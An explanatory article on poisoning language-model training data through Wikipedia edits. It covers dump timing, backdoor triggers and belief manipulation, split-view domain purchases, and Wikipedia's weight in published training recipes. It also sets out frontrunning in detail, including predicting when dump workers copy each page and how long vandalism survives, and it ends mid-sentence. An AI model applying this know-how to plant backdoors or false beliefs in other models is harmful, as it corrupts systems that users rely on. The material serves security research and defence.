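# Poisoning AI Training Data Through Wikipedia and Other Editable Web Sources

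## How a public edit becomes training data

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from enormous collections of text, most of which include a copy of Wikipedia. Data poisoning means placing text in such a collection to change how the trained model behaves. Because almost anyone can edit Wikipedia, an attacker can do this without breaking into a computer system. The attacker alters an article, a program copies it along with millions of others, and a developer trains a model on the copies. Volunteers may remove the alteration within minutes, but it will remain in the copied text if the program reached the page before they did.

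### Revisions, reverts and dumps

When an editor publishes a change to a wiki page, the software saves it as a new revision, records the time and the editor's name, and shows readers the newest revision. Earlier revisions stay available under the page's history tab. A revert restores an earlier state of the page, and Wikipedia's *Help:Reverting* describes several ways to do it. An editor can open an old revision and publish it again, or use "undo" to remove a single edit while keeping later ones. Administrators and some trusted editors also have "rollback", which reverts the latest run of edits by one person with a single click. Each method saves the revert as a new revision and leaves the unwanted text in the page's history, where anyone can read it unless an administrator hides it.

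Wikipedia forbids automated programs from scraping the live site, so people who want the whole encyclopedia download a dump, a free bulk copy published by the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind Wikipedia. The foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page describes it as a complete copy of all public Wikimedia wikis as editable source text. The foundation ran two dumps a month until January 2026, when it ended the mid-month run, according to *Publish Dumps 2 … and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public task tracker.

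Some dump files hold every revision of every page. Others hold only the current revision, which is the natural choice for someone who just wants the encyclopedia's text. Each page appears in such a file once, in the version that was live when the dump program reached it. If that version contains a malicious edit, the edit stays in the file even if an editor reverts it on the website an hour later. The next dump will contain the clean page, but a developer who already has the older file doesn't have to replace it. Copies of Wikipedia preserved false text long before language models existed. When Wikipedia replaced a defamatory biography of the American journalist John Seigenthaler in 2005, the false version stayed up for another three weeks on sites that republished Wikipedia's text.

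### From the dump to the model

A developer combines the dump with far larger quantities of web pages, books and code into a pretraining corpus. Software removes duplicates, text in unwanted languages and pages with low quality scores, then splits the remaining text into tokens, which are typically words or pieces of words. Large corpora contain trillions of tokens. During pretraining, the model learns grammar, facts and associations by repeatedly predicting the next token. Developers often run several epochs, or full passes, over sources they rate highly, including Wikipedia.

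This stage produces a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers turn it into a chatbot by training it further on example conversations and on judgements about which of several answers is better. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers often check and curate this later material by hand, whereas nobody can read through a whole pretraining corpus. An outsider therefore has a better chance of getting text into the pretraining data, but that text is a small part of the corpus, and the model is then trained further on the post-training data.

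### What an attacker might want

One aim of poisoning is to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a chosen trigger. Suppose an attacker adds a meaningless code word to the English Wikipedia article on a Norwegian village, follows it with a sentence in German, and does the same on many other pages. If the attack works, the model writes ordinary English until a user's text contains the code word, and then switches to German. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted this same language switch experimentally in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The switch is harmless, but it stands in for more serious backdoors, such as one that makes a model comply with dangerous requests. Because the model behaves normally without the trigger, the developer's usual tests can miss the backdoor.

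Belief manipulation needs no trigger, because the attacker wants the model to make a certain claim or express a certain preference whenever the subject comes up. An attacker might edit the article on the Yangtze to say that the river is longer than the Nile, or the article on a printer brand to say that it is more reliable than its rival. Zhang and colleagues, who give both examples, observe that this kind of poisoning can reach every user who asks the model about the topic.

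A third attacker pastes a run of random characters into an article, hoping that the model will produce gibberish too. Researchers call this a denial-of-service attack. In their experiments, they usually tie the gibberish to a trigger, which makes this attack a backdoor as well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a publisher could place the trigger on its own web pages, so that a model that fetched them could not produce sensible text about them.

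*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, lists known cases of poisoning outside the laboratory, including Gmail's spam filter, a malware classifier, and Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted within a day of its release in 2016. All of these systems kept learning from whatever the public sent them. A language model trained on a dump doesn't keep learning this way, so an attacker must plant the text beforehand and wait for a training run that may be months away.

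### Four conditions

For an edit to change a finished chatbot, four things have to happen:

1. The edit is live when the program copies the page.
2. The corpus builder keeps the text through filtering, removal of duplicates and any rewriting.
3. The model learns from the text, so that its behaviour changes measurably.
4. The change survives post-training.

The first two conditions together give the inclusion probability, the chance that text placed on a live page ends up in the finished corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, calculate it for comments on ordinary websites by multiplying the chance of passing each stage, given that the text passed the stage before. For a wiki edit the same reasoning gives

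P(included) = P(live when copied) × P(kept, given that it was live when copied).

An attacker who needs *n* poisoned pages in the corpus must attempt about *n*/*p* edits, where *p* is the probability that an edit gets into the corpus. If one edit in ten got through, 250 poisoned pages would take about 2,500 edits.

No single kind of study covers the whole chain. Evidence on the first condition comes from edit logs. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), which set out the Wikipedia attack, used public records to reconstruct when pages get copied and how fast reverts arrive. The researchers made no edits themselves because they thought it unethical to plant vandalism for research. For the second condition, Graf and colleagues inserted text into stored copies of web pages and ran them through one openly published filtering pipeline. Commercial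 developers keep their pipelines private, and those may let through more or less of the inserted text.

Testing the third and fourth conditions requires training models. Souly and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues put poisoned documents straight into the training data, so they assume the first two conditions are met. Their results can show what happens once the text is in a corpus, but not how often an edit would get there. The fourth condition also needs to be tested separately from the third. Zhang and colleagues found that three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after post-training. Graf and colleagues found that a planted preference was clear in base models but faded after post-training, and faded more in their larger models.

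The conditions also conflict with one another. Random characters after a trigger make a backdoor that is easy to measure, but any reader will recognise the edit as vandalism. A false but plausible sentence with a footnote may stay on the page for much longer. Plausible claims also survived better when Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite poisoned pages, as some corpus builders do to their source text. The rewriting removed all the gibberish but kept most of the planted claims.

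### Why an encyclopedia, and what protects it

Editing Wikipedia is free, and its use in AI training is public knowledge. Researchers who publish their corpora list it as a source. The Wikimedia Foundation calls it "one of the highest-quality datasets in the world for training AI" in a post quoted in Techdirt's *Wikipedia Grapples With New Challenges From AI*. Constellation Research's *Wikimedia Enterprise adds more LLM providers* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity are customers of the foundation's commercial data service. An attacker who edits Wikipedia can therefore be fairly confident that AI developers will collect the page, which is much less certain for a post on an obscure forum.

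Wikipedia is also attractive to attackers because it is trusted. Zhang and colleagues remark that people often treat it as the "golden source of knowledge" and that developers often give it extra weight in training. Some developers even train their quality filters to favour web pages that resemble Wikipedia, which gives text already in an article an advantage in passing them. But Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open corpus, which is why Graf and colleagues turned to comment sections instead.

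An attacker faces several defences. Bots scan new edits and revert obvious vandalism. Volunteers patrol a public list of recent changes, and any registered user can keep a watchlist to follow edits to chosen pages. An edit filter checks for phrases typical of vandals. Administrators can also close a page to newcomers. On the English Wikipedia, the lightest common form of protection allows edits only from accounts that are at least four days old and have made at least ten edits, while a stricter form requires 30 days and 500 edits. Administrators can block accounts, and a few trusted users can inspect the network addresses behind accounts to find one person operating several. Because page histories are public, anyone who finds one malicious edit can check the account's other edits.

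These measures most hinder an attack that needs many pages. Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Carlini and colleagues estimated, conservatively, that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits to the English Wikipedia would make it into a dump. At that rate, an attacker would need nearly 4,000 edits to get 250 poisoned documents into a dump, most of them within the day or so that the copying took, and more if a corpus builder then filtered some out. Carlini and colleagues expected rate limits and blocks to stop an attacker well short of what their estimate allows in principle. An attacker targeting only a few pages has an easier task and can repeat an edit after each revert.

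Edits that follow the rules largely bypass these defences. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied 125 edits by the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a volunteer group that includes Gnauck and adds sourced passages on animal welfare to articles about supermarkets, restaurant chains and politicians. They found that these passages influenced how small language models predicted text about animal welfare, and they argue that such work differs from an adversarial attack because the content is factual and within policy. That distinction is fair as far as honesty goes, but the mechanism is the same, and a campaign with worse motives could copy the method by choosing true, well-sourced facts for the slant they produce. Patrollers look for vandalism and policy breaches, and would find neither in such edits.

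### Frontrunning and split-view poisoning

Frontrunning means timing an edit to just before a page is copied. Carlini and colleagues also describe a second attack, split-view poisoning, which targets datasets that are distributed differently. A Wikipedia dump contains the text itself, but many image datasets contain only a list of web addresses with captions, because storing and republishing billions of pictures would be expensive and would raise copyright and privacy problems. Each user of the list downloads the pictures separately, sometimes years after the compilers looked at them.

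In the meantime, some website owners stop paying for their domain names. Anyone can then buy those domains and serve whatever they like at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues examined ten such datasets and found lapsed domains for sale in every one. For $60 a year, they could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned image links. COYO-700M had taken nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 to buy.

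The team bought six domains from each dataset to learn whether anyone still downloaded the older lists. They logged the requests and returned only an error message. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also swapped 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model mislabelled the targeted picture in 60% of trials. They searched two datasets for signs of a real attack of this kind and found none.

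The remedy is for compilers to publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of each file, with the list, so that users can discard any picture that has changed. Six of the datasets adopted it after the team's warning. The drawback is that users also discard usable pictures, because harmless changes such as resizing alter the hash too. Of 2.9 million pictures still online from one 2018 dataset, only 1.1 million matched their originals.

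A Wikipedia vandal has to know when a page will be copied, because the edit lasts only minutes or hours, whereas a split-view attacker owns the web address and can wait for victims to download from it. Checking hashes does not detect the vandal's edit, since every user of a poisoned dump receives exactly the file that the Wikimedia Foundation published.

### Training and retrieval

Many chatbots also retrieve web pages while they answer a question, so a false edit can mislead a model without any training. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's data service, offers bulk snapshots, which suit training, and a separate feed that returns the latest revision of any single article, which suits retrieval. A retrieved edit can take effect at once, and it stops working once an editor reverts it and the fetching system has refreshed its copy. An edit in a training corpus has no effect until a developer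 trains a model on it, and reverting the edit on Wikipedia after that cannot remove it from the model.

Security researchers distinguish poisoning a model's training data from tampering with material it uses after training. Vassilev and colleagues list data poisoning separately from indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while it is working. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes attacks that add a few poisoned entries to the database a model consults, and notes that these involve no training. Press stories about vandalism that "fooled an AI" often concern this kind of lookup. In November 2018, a vandal put an obscene picture at the top of the Wikipedia article on Donald Trump, and Apple's assistant Siri briefly showed it to people who asked about him. Siri was displaying content from the page and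 had not been trained on the edit.

Turning off a chatbot's web access and asking again will usually show whether the chatbot retrieved a falsehood or learned it in training, although a falsehood that persists may have entered the training data from somewhere other than Wikipedia. The two routes can also work together. In the denial-of-service attack that Zhang and colleagues describe, the model learns during training how to respond to a trigger, and a page it retrieves much later contains that trigger.

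## Wikipedia's weight in published training recipes

Once an altered article is in a corpus, its influence depends partly on how often the model is trained on it. Developers determine this when they choose the mix, which is the proportion of training text that comes from each source. They can upsample a source, giving it more weight than its size implies, usually by training on it for several epochs. Some developers publish these figures in full, which makes it possible to calculate how often a model is trained on a single sentence from Wikipedia.

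The repetition factor is the average number of passes over a source:

repetition factor = (share of the mix × training tokens) ÷ tokens in the source

If a source of 4 billion tokens makes up 2% of a run of 1 trillion tokens, the software draws 20 billion tokens from it and uses each article five times on average. If the average is below one, the software skips part of the source and may never use an altered article. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *Repetition Mismatch* and stress that the average rises with the length of the run. A developer who trains for twice as long on the same mix doubles the number of times the software uses each Wikipedia article.

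### GPT-3, The Pile and LLaMA

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), lists 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, well under 1% of the text the company had collected. OpenAI raised Wikipedia's share to 3% of the training mix. During training on 300 billion tokens, the model went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but through less than half of the main web crawl. Each pass over the Pile, an open corpus that the research group EleutherAI released at the end of 2020, includes three passes over the English Wikipedia. Meta's first LLaMA models (2023) took 4.5% of their training text from Wikipedia in 20 languages, and went through it 2.45 times but through their web pages little more than once.

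### OLMo 2 and its mid-training stage

Recent recipes often finish with mid-training, a short late stage of pretraining on a smaller mix of text that the developers judge to be high quality. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) documents both stages for OLMo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that releases its training data along with its models. The paper reports a combined 3.7 billion tokens from Wikipedia and Wikibooks, a sister site for textbooks. That is about 0.095% of the 3.9 trillion tokens in the main pretraining mix, nearly all of which come from web pages.

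The three mid-training mixes contain roughly 50, 100 and 300 billion tokens. The two smaller mixes contain the whole Wikipedia and Wikibooks source once, and the largest contains it four times.

| OLMo 2 mix | Share from Wikipedia and Wikibooks | Copies of the source | Density compared with main pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining, 3.9 trillion tokens | 0.095% | 1 | 1 |
| Mid-training, 50 billion | 7.11% | 1 | 75 times |
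| Mid-training, 100 billion | 3.57% | 1 | 38 times |
| Mid-training, 300 billion | 4.86% | 4 | 51 times |

Suppose the copy of Wikipedia in this corpus contains one false sentence. The 7-billion-parameter model, the smallest that Walsh and colleagues mid-trained in several parallel runs, is trained on that sentence once during main pretraining, among 3.9 trillion tokens. The team then started three separate mid-training runs from that model, each on the same 50-billion-token mix in a different random order, and averaged the three results to get the final model. Each run includes the sentence once more, so each of the three averaged models has been trained on it twice rather than four times, because no run builds on another.

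The 13-billion-parameter model was pretrained on 5 trillion tokens, more than the pretraining mix contains, so it trained on the sentence about 1.3 times on average. Three of its four mid-training runs used the 100-billion-token mix, and each added one more pass over the sentence. The fourth used the 300-billion-token mix and added four passes, for a total of about 5.3 in that run, whose result counts for a quarter of the final average. The 32-billion-parameter model went through the same four runs after a longer pretraining, and its corresponding total is about 5.6.

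The table also shows that repeating Wikipedia more often doesn't necessarily make it a larger share of the mix. The 300-billion-token mix repeats Wikipedia four times, but Wikipedia makes up a smaller share of it than of the 50-billion-token mix, which includes it once. In main pretraining, about one token in 1,050 comes from Wikipedia or Wikibooks, compared with one in 14 in the smallest mid-training mix. A false sentence in that smallest mix is diluted by far less other text, and the model is trained on it close to the end of training.

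It is harder to say whether the model therefore learns the sentence better. During mid-training, the software steadily shrinks the learning rate, the size of the adjustment that the model makes after each batch of text, until it reaches zero. A sentence that appears in the last few steps therefore has almost no effect. Still, the stage as a whole clearly affects what the models know. On Natural Questions, a test of factual questions with answers in Wikipedia, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 29.0 to 36.9, and the 13-billion-parameter model's from 34.6 to 46.7. These gains cannot be credited to Wikipedia alone, since the mix also contained filtered web pages, academic papers, mathematics and worked instructions. Walsh and colleagues did not test Wikipedia's weight separately either. Wikipedia made up between 0.9% and 1.9% of their trial mixes built around better web text, well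 below its 7.11% share of the mix used for the 7-billion-parameter model.

### The Common Pile, K2-V2 and Olmo 3

Later open recipes treat Wikipedia in quite different ways. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text and trained two 7-billion-parameter models on a filtered version. To set the weights, they trained a small model on each of the larger sources and raised the share of those whose models did well. They aimed for at most six passes over any source in a run of 1 trillion tokens. They assumed the smaller sources were of high quality and gave them six passes without testing them. For the second model, they went through the same mix about twice, repeating some sources 16 times. They call this repetition excessive and doubt that it gave the best result the data could support.

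*K2-V2* (2025), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, describes a 70-billion-parameter model trained on about 12 trillion tokens. The team removed duplicates from its corpus, then used the number of duplicates as a sign of quality. A web page with two to five copies got a weight of 3, and the weight rose in steps to 10 for pages with more than a thousand copies. Documents from outside the web crawl got a weight of 2 if they had appeared more than once. This rule hardly affected Wikipedia, because articles with duplicates make up about 0.6% of the training text from the plain Wikipedia copy.

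That copy makes up about 0.9% of the K2-V2 mix, roughly ten times Wikipedia's share of OLMo 2's main pretraining data, though the K2-V2 copy covers hundreds of languages. It is unclear how many times the articles were repeated in training, because the team reports the size of its sources in words rather than tokens. The 0.9% share is about 110 billion tokens, and the source contains 15 billion words. Seven tokens per word would be high for English, which suggests that the model was trained on the articles more than once. But the team counted words by the spaces between them, and Chinese and Japanese use hardly any spaces, so a long passage in either language may count as only a few words.

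Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, instead trained on only part of its Wikipedia text. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, started from a pool of almost 10 billion documents. Wikipedia and Wikibooks contributed 6.67 million of them, which is the 0.067% that led Graf and colleagues to look elsewhere for an attack. The training mix included 2.51 billion of this source's 3.69 billion tokens, a repetition factor of 0.68, and these tokens made up 0.04% of the mix. Only 4.24 million of the 6.67 million documents contributed any text, so about one altered article in three would have dropped out at this step, whatever its quality. An attacker's estimate of the inclusion probability has to allow for such sampling.

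Ettinger and colleagues explain that a small source may have little effect in main pretraining and is better kept for mid-training. Yet their 100-billion-token mid-training mix lists 3 billion tokens of reading-comprehension exercises based on Wikipedia instead of plain Wikipedia text. The team made these exercises by having another language model, Qwen2.5, write questions and answers about Wikipedia passages. They make up 3% of the mix, about 70 times the share of plain Wikipedia text in main pretraining. A run of random characters would probably not survive this process in a usable form, but a false date or a false claim about a company could easily become the expected answer to an exercise.

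Olmo 3 does repeat other sources. Its training mix contains about three times as many tokens of code as the pool, and about four and a half times as many from a set of mathematical web pages. The team sorted general web pages into 24 topics, with 20 quality levels in each, and gave the better levels more weight, up to a limit of seven copies. In their example, they discard the worst 40% of pages and include the best 5% seven times. A copy of a Wikipedia article on another website could therefore get more weight than the same article in the Wikipedia source.

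### Why builders repeat text

Modern training runs use more text than the best sources can supply, so developers must either repeat those sources or add worse ones. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to about four passes over the same data work as well as fresh data, and that each further pass helps less. Zhou and colleagues build on this result.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia text. They mixed ordinary web pages with WikiText, a set of 117 million tokens from articles that Wikipedia's editors have rated Good or Featured, and trained models of five sizes on up to 3.74 billion tokens. For each size, they looked for the share of WikiText that best helped the model predict Wikipedia articles held back from training. The two largest models, with 757 million and 1.17 billion parameters, did best with about five passes through WikiText, while the smallest, with 30 million,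 did best with about 24, because larger models learn more from each pass.

This test favours Wikipedia because the researchers scored the models only on Wikipedia text. Even so, the larger models gained nothing from a tenth or twentieth pass. The models are also tiny by current standards, and Zhou and colleagues leave open whether the same mixes would do best on practical tasks.

Zhou and colleagues' main finding is that developers can overweight Wikipedia by accident. Developers usually tune a mix in short runs and use the result for the full one. In a run one-sixteenth as long, the largest model did best on WikiText alone, without any web pages, because the run ended before repetition made the articles less useful. Keeping that mix for the full run would have meant training on every article 32 times. In the full run, the best share of WikiText was 15%. As a remedy, the researchers tested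 shrinking the sources along with the run, so that the short run repeats the articles as often as the full one will.

The other recent evidence for repetition is weaker. Walsh and colleagues repeated a small set of mathematics text during mid-training and tested the model on 200 school mathematics problems. It solved 63.5% after one copy, 66% after two and 65% after four, so the best and worst results differ by five problems. Ettinger and colleagues compared ways of choosing 250 billion tokens from a pool of 1 trillion. Training on several copies of the best 5% of pages and single copies of others produced better models than training on one copy of the best 25%.

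OLMo 2 sets one weight for all of Wikipedia, K2-V2 sets weights by document, and Olmo 3 scores whole web pages, so none of them weighs individual sentences. Adding one false sentence to a long, well-written article would barely change the article's weight, and the sentence would get that same weight. An attacker who put the claim on a new website would first have to get the page through the filters, and the page would not start with the article's weight. However, training repeatedly on one altered article is not equivalent to training on many altered articles, and the experiments on how many poisoned documents an attack needs count documents, not repetitions.

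### Copies that the recipes do not count

A recipe's Wikipedia share covers only text taken from a Wikipedia dump. Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages behind most of these corpora, also contains pages from Wikipedia's site and from the many mirrors that republish its articles. Crawlers and mirrors may copy an article at a different time from the dump, so an edit that missed the dump can still enter through the web portion. The recipes do not show how much of the web text comes from Wikipedia.

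Dataset builders remove duplicates, including many mirrors of Wikipedia. Kandpal and colleagues treat two documents as duplicates if they share more than 90% of their 20-grams, which are overlapping sequences of 20 words. Inserting a 25-word sentence into an article creates 44 new sequences. If the article has more than about 460 words, the altered version still counts as a duplicate of the clean one, so only one stays in the corpus.

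The dataset builder's rule determines which duplicate stays. The K2 Team kept documents from curated sources such as Wikipedia over pages from the web crawl, and newer documents over older ones. Under that rule, an altered article in the Wikipedia copy would displace clean versions from the web. The team found few duplicates in its Wikipedia text, which suggests that this seldom happened.

For Olmo 3's web pages, Ettinger and colleagues kept the most recently crawled version in each group of near-duplicates. They compared pages only within each of 32 portions of the data, so near-duplicates in different portions could remain. They then deleted extra copies of identical passages of 500 bytes or more, along with any short stretch of text between two deleted passages. Deleting these short stretches can remove a false sentence from a mirror page if the clean text around it also appears elsewhere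 and the software keeps that other copy.

Text derived from Wikipedia is harder to detect, because its wording or arrangement has changed. *K2-V2* includes a second Wikipedia source, Wikipedia-Extended, which makes up almost another 0.9% of the mix. To build it, the K2 Team took each article and added the abstracts, or short summaries, of all the articles it links to, using DBpedia, a database of information extracted from Wikipedia. The extended set has 46 billion words, three times as many as the plain articles. If the opening of the article on Norway contained a false sentence when DBpedia processed it, that sentence would appear after the text of every article in the set that links to Norway. An attacker's change to the opening of a much-linked article would therefore have far more effect on this corpus than the same change further down the page.

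Wikipedia text also enters pretraining through question-and-answer datasets, many of which researchers built from its passages. The Common Pile's list of such datasets includes HotpotQA, Natural Questions and five entries for versions of SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs first released in 2016. OLMo 2's smallest mid-training mix takes 16.6% of its text from FLAN, a large collection that contains several of these datasets, though the team removed items that overlapped with its tests. An error in a Wikipedia paragraph that went into SQuAD in 2016 can therefore still reach a new model, even if the builder's copy of Wikipedia is clean.

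The Common Pile also includes Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Few readers see these pages. Kandpal and colleagues also added about 330,000 wikis unaffiliated with the Wikimedia Foundation, using the latest copy of each from a volunteer-run archive.

### Quality filters

Some developers have also used Wikipedia to decide which other web pages to keep. OpenAI trained the web filter for GPT-3 on examples of good text that included Wikipedia articles. For LLaMA, Meta trained a classifier to distinguish pages cited as references in Wikipedia from randomly chosen pages, and discarded pages it did not classify as references.

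The recent open recipes have moved away from this. The web filters behind OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 were trained on instructions, chatbot conversations and answers from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. For mid-training, Walsh and colleagues added a second filter, trained on more than 400,000 pages that a language model had scored for academic subject matter and polish. The K2 Team combined a learned filter with a score for layout features such as headings, lists and tables. Encyclopedia articles would probably do well under both because of how they are written and laid out. None of these filters checks facts, so a false claim in the same style would do equally well.

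### Languages other than English

Wikipedia matters more in languages with less text on the web. Google trained multilingual BERT, a 2018 language model, on Wikipedia alone, in 104 languages. Meta kept only English pages when it filtered the web crawls for LLaMA, so Wikipedia editions in 20 languages supplied most of the model's non-English training text.

K2-V2 follows a similar pattern on a much larger scale. Its general web text is in English, and a separate collection contains 203 billion words in Arabic. For other languages, the K2 Team used two sources it calls high-quality, Wikipedia and the proceedings of the European Parliament. The Wikipedia copy covers 323 language editions, and the parliamentary text covers about ten of those languages. For most of the rest, such as Swahili or Icelandic, Wikipedia is the only listed source meant to supply the language.

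Wikipedia's share of a whole corpus can hide a much larger share of the text in a smaller language. Wikipedia makes up less than 2% of the K2-V2 mix, even with the extended version, but it may account for nearly all the Icelandic text used in pretraining. A few hundred altered articles would be a trivial fraction of the English text but a noticeable part of the Icelandic. Other open recipes reveal little about this problem because they concentrate on English. The Common Pile filters out other languages, and Olmo 3 takes its Wikipedia text only from the English and Simple English editions, the latter of which uses a limited vocabulary.

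### Old copies in new models

Wikipedia dumps are tedious to convert into clean text because they are full of templates, tables and formatting codes. Many developers therefore use a copy that someone else has already converted, and these copies become outdated. Olmo 3 came out in late 2025 and includes web pages up to the end of 2024, but Ettinger and colleagues took its Wikipedia text from Dolma, an earlier corpus by the same laboratory, and give the text's cut-off date as March 2023. Walsh and colleagues had also used Dolma's Wikipedia text for OLMo 2, although they downloaded a new copy of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange from September 2024.

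The K2 Team used the ready-made Wikipedia copy on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. The widely used version there comes from the dump of 1 November 2023, two years before K2-V2 appeared, and an older version dates from March 2022. Research models use even older text. In 2026, Zhou and colleagues used WikiText, which dates from 2016. In 2025, Kandpal and colleagues trained a comparison model on The Pile, whose Wikipedia text comes from a March 2020 dump. Their own corpus is the exception here, because they used Wikipedia dumps from March 2025 and released the corpus that same year.

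Because the dump was reused, a malicious edit that was live when the dump program reached the page in March 2023 could have entered the training data for two generations of OLMo models, even if a volunteer reverted it within the hour. But an edit made in 2025 could not have entered Olmo 3 through its Wikipedia source. Someone who edits Wikipedia to influence the next model cannot know whether its developer will download a new dump or reuse one from years ago.

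### What leading laboratories disclose

Detailed figures for recent models come only from developers who publish their data. OpenAI gave Wikipedia's exact share for GPT-3 in 2020, but in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 it withheld how it had built the training set. The K2 Team complains that the data behind the strongest models has increasingly become a "black box". Several leading companies pay for Wikimedia Enterprise's data service, which gives them access to recent text, but they have not disclosed how much weight they give that text or whether they still train on older copies.

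Filling the gap with shares from open recipes would be risky. Kandpal and colleagues cite Qwen3 8B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as having trained on 36 trillion tokens. If a run of that length gave Wikipedia and Wikibooks the same 0.095% share as OLMo 2's main pretraining, it would go through a source of the same size about nine times, well past the point at which Zhou and colleagues' larger models stopped benefiting. A developer training on that many tokens could lower the share, add other language editions or rewrite the articles into new forms, as the Olmo 3 team did with its exercises. Each choice would change how often a model is trained on an altered sentence.

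## Timing an edit to a dump

This weighting doesn't help an attacker whose edit never gets into a dump. Frontrunning works only if the attacker can predict when the dump program will reach a page. Carlini and colleagues measured how closely an outsider could predict that moment and how often an edit would last until then. They released their study in 2023 and published it at a leading security conference in 2024, but the edits and dumps they analysed date from 2021 and 2022.

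### How the program moved through Wikipedia

In 2022, Wikimedia started a dump of the English Wikipedia on the 1st and the 20th of each month. Wikipedia's software gives each new page a number. Several copies of the dump program, called workers, ran at the same time, and each went through one range of page numbers from lowest to highest.

Wikimedia's *Data dumps/FAQ* gives the number of pieces as 27. The machine had 32 processor cores, but some jobs failed when the engineers ran 32 at once. The oldest pages have the lowest page numbers and the longest histories, so the engineers put fewer of them in each piece to make all the pieces take about the same time.

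The program first wrote stub files, which listed pages and revisions without their text, and then fetched the text of every listed revision. The dump therefore contained the revision of each article that was newest when the program wrote the stub files. If an editor reverted vandalism after that but before the program fetched the text, the dump still contained the vandalism.

A dump doesn't show the whole encyclopedia at one instant, because each step reads the live database at the time it runs. Ariel Glenn, who maintained the dumps, explained this to a Wiktionary editor who had assumed otherwise, in a discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, *Produce stub dumps for all wikis* (2015). At that time, the lists for the English Wikipedia took more than two days and the rest of the dump another 13. By 2022, according to Carlini and colleagues, the worker processes got through all the articles in nearly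 a day.

During that day, the cut-off for edits differed from page to page. Suppose one worker starts on page 1,000,000 at midnight, while the worker on the range below reaches its last page, 999,999, at 10 p.m. that day. An edit to page 1,000,000 at 1 a.m. misses the dump, but an edit to page 999,999 gets in even at 9 p.m. The team plotted the edits made around the dump of 1 June 2022 by page number and time. The boundary between included and missed edits was jagged like a saw's edge, because each worker had started at the bottom of its own range.

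### Dating the last dump and predicting the next

Wikimedia published the progress of each dump while it ran, so anyone could see when it had started. The workers also kept nearly the same pace from one dump to the next. A page that a worker reached six hours into one dump would come up about six hours into the following one:

predicted copying time = start of the new dump + (page's copying time in the last dump − start of the last dump)

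The dump files do not record when the program copied each page, so the team reconstructed those times from Wikipedia's public record of edits. The program must have copied each page after the last edit included in the dump and before the first edit left out of it. Those two edits are often several days apart, so a single page's edits give only a rough time.

Each worker copies its pages in order, so the time it copied each page can be estimated much more tightly. Suppose the dump includes an edit made to page 500 at 14:10 but not one made to page 900 at 14:50. The worker must have copied page 500 after 14:10 and page 900 before 14:50, so it copied every page from 500 to 900 between those times, including pages that nobody had edited for months.

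The team fitted a straight line through these intervals for each worker to get one estimated time per page. The far end of the interval was on average 27 minutes from the estimate, so the true error was usually smaller.

The team tested the forecasts by predicting one dump's copying times from the previous dump and comparing the predictions with the times reconstructed afterwards. Most predictions were within about 30 minutes. They tended to err in one direction because the dumps were getting slightly faster. The predictions ran late according to the paper's text but early according to the caption of its error chart, though the correction described below would handle either. The reconstructed times are also estimates, so the team added their error to the prediction error and concluded that an attacker could place an edit within about an hour of the copying time.

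### How fast editors reverted

An attacker who can time an edit only to within an hour needs it to last about an hour. Planting vandalism and timing its removal would have been the most accurate test, but the team had ruled that out, so they collected every edit to the English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022 and looked for reverts. They counted an edit as a revert if its summary, the short note that editors leave with a change, contained one of a fixed set of phrases that Wikipedians use to mark reverts, such as "rv". They assumed that each revert removed the edit immediately before it, and counted the time between the two as how long that edit survived.

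By this measure, editors removed half of the reverted edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Of these edits, about 35% lasted more than half an hour and about 32% more than an hour. One that lasted half an hour therefore had roughly a 90% chance of lasting another half hour, so an attacker would gain little from predicting the copying time to within 30 minutes instead of an hour.

The method can underestimate how long vandalism survives. If someone made a harmless edit after the vandalism and an editor then reverted both, the team measured from the harmless edit. The data also omit false statements that nobody found and those that an editor removed without using a recognised phrase.

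The 32% figure also errs in the other direction because it averages over all kinds of reverted edits. Editors revert disputed wording and sources as well as vandalism, and a disputed sentence may stay up much longer than a line of random characters. An attacker would probably do better than 32% with a plausible false date and worse with gibberish.

### Too early or too late

A malicious edit misses the dump if the attacker makes it after the worker has copied the page, or if an editor reverts it before the worker copies the page. Making all the edits earlier reduces the number that come too late, but gives editors more time to find each one.

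Carlini and colleagues expressed this trade-off as a formula. In slightly simpler notation than theirs, the share of edits that get into the dump is at least

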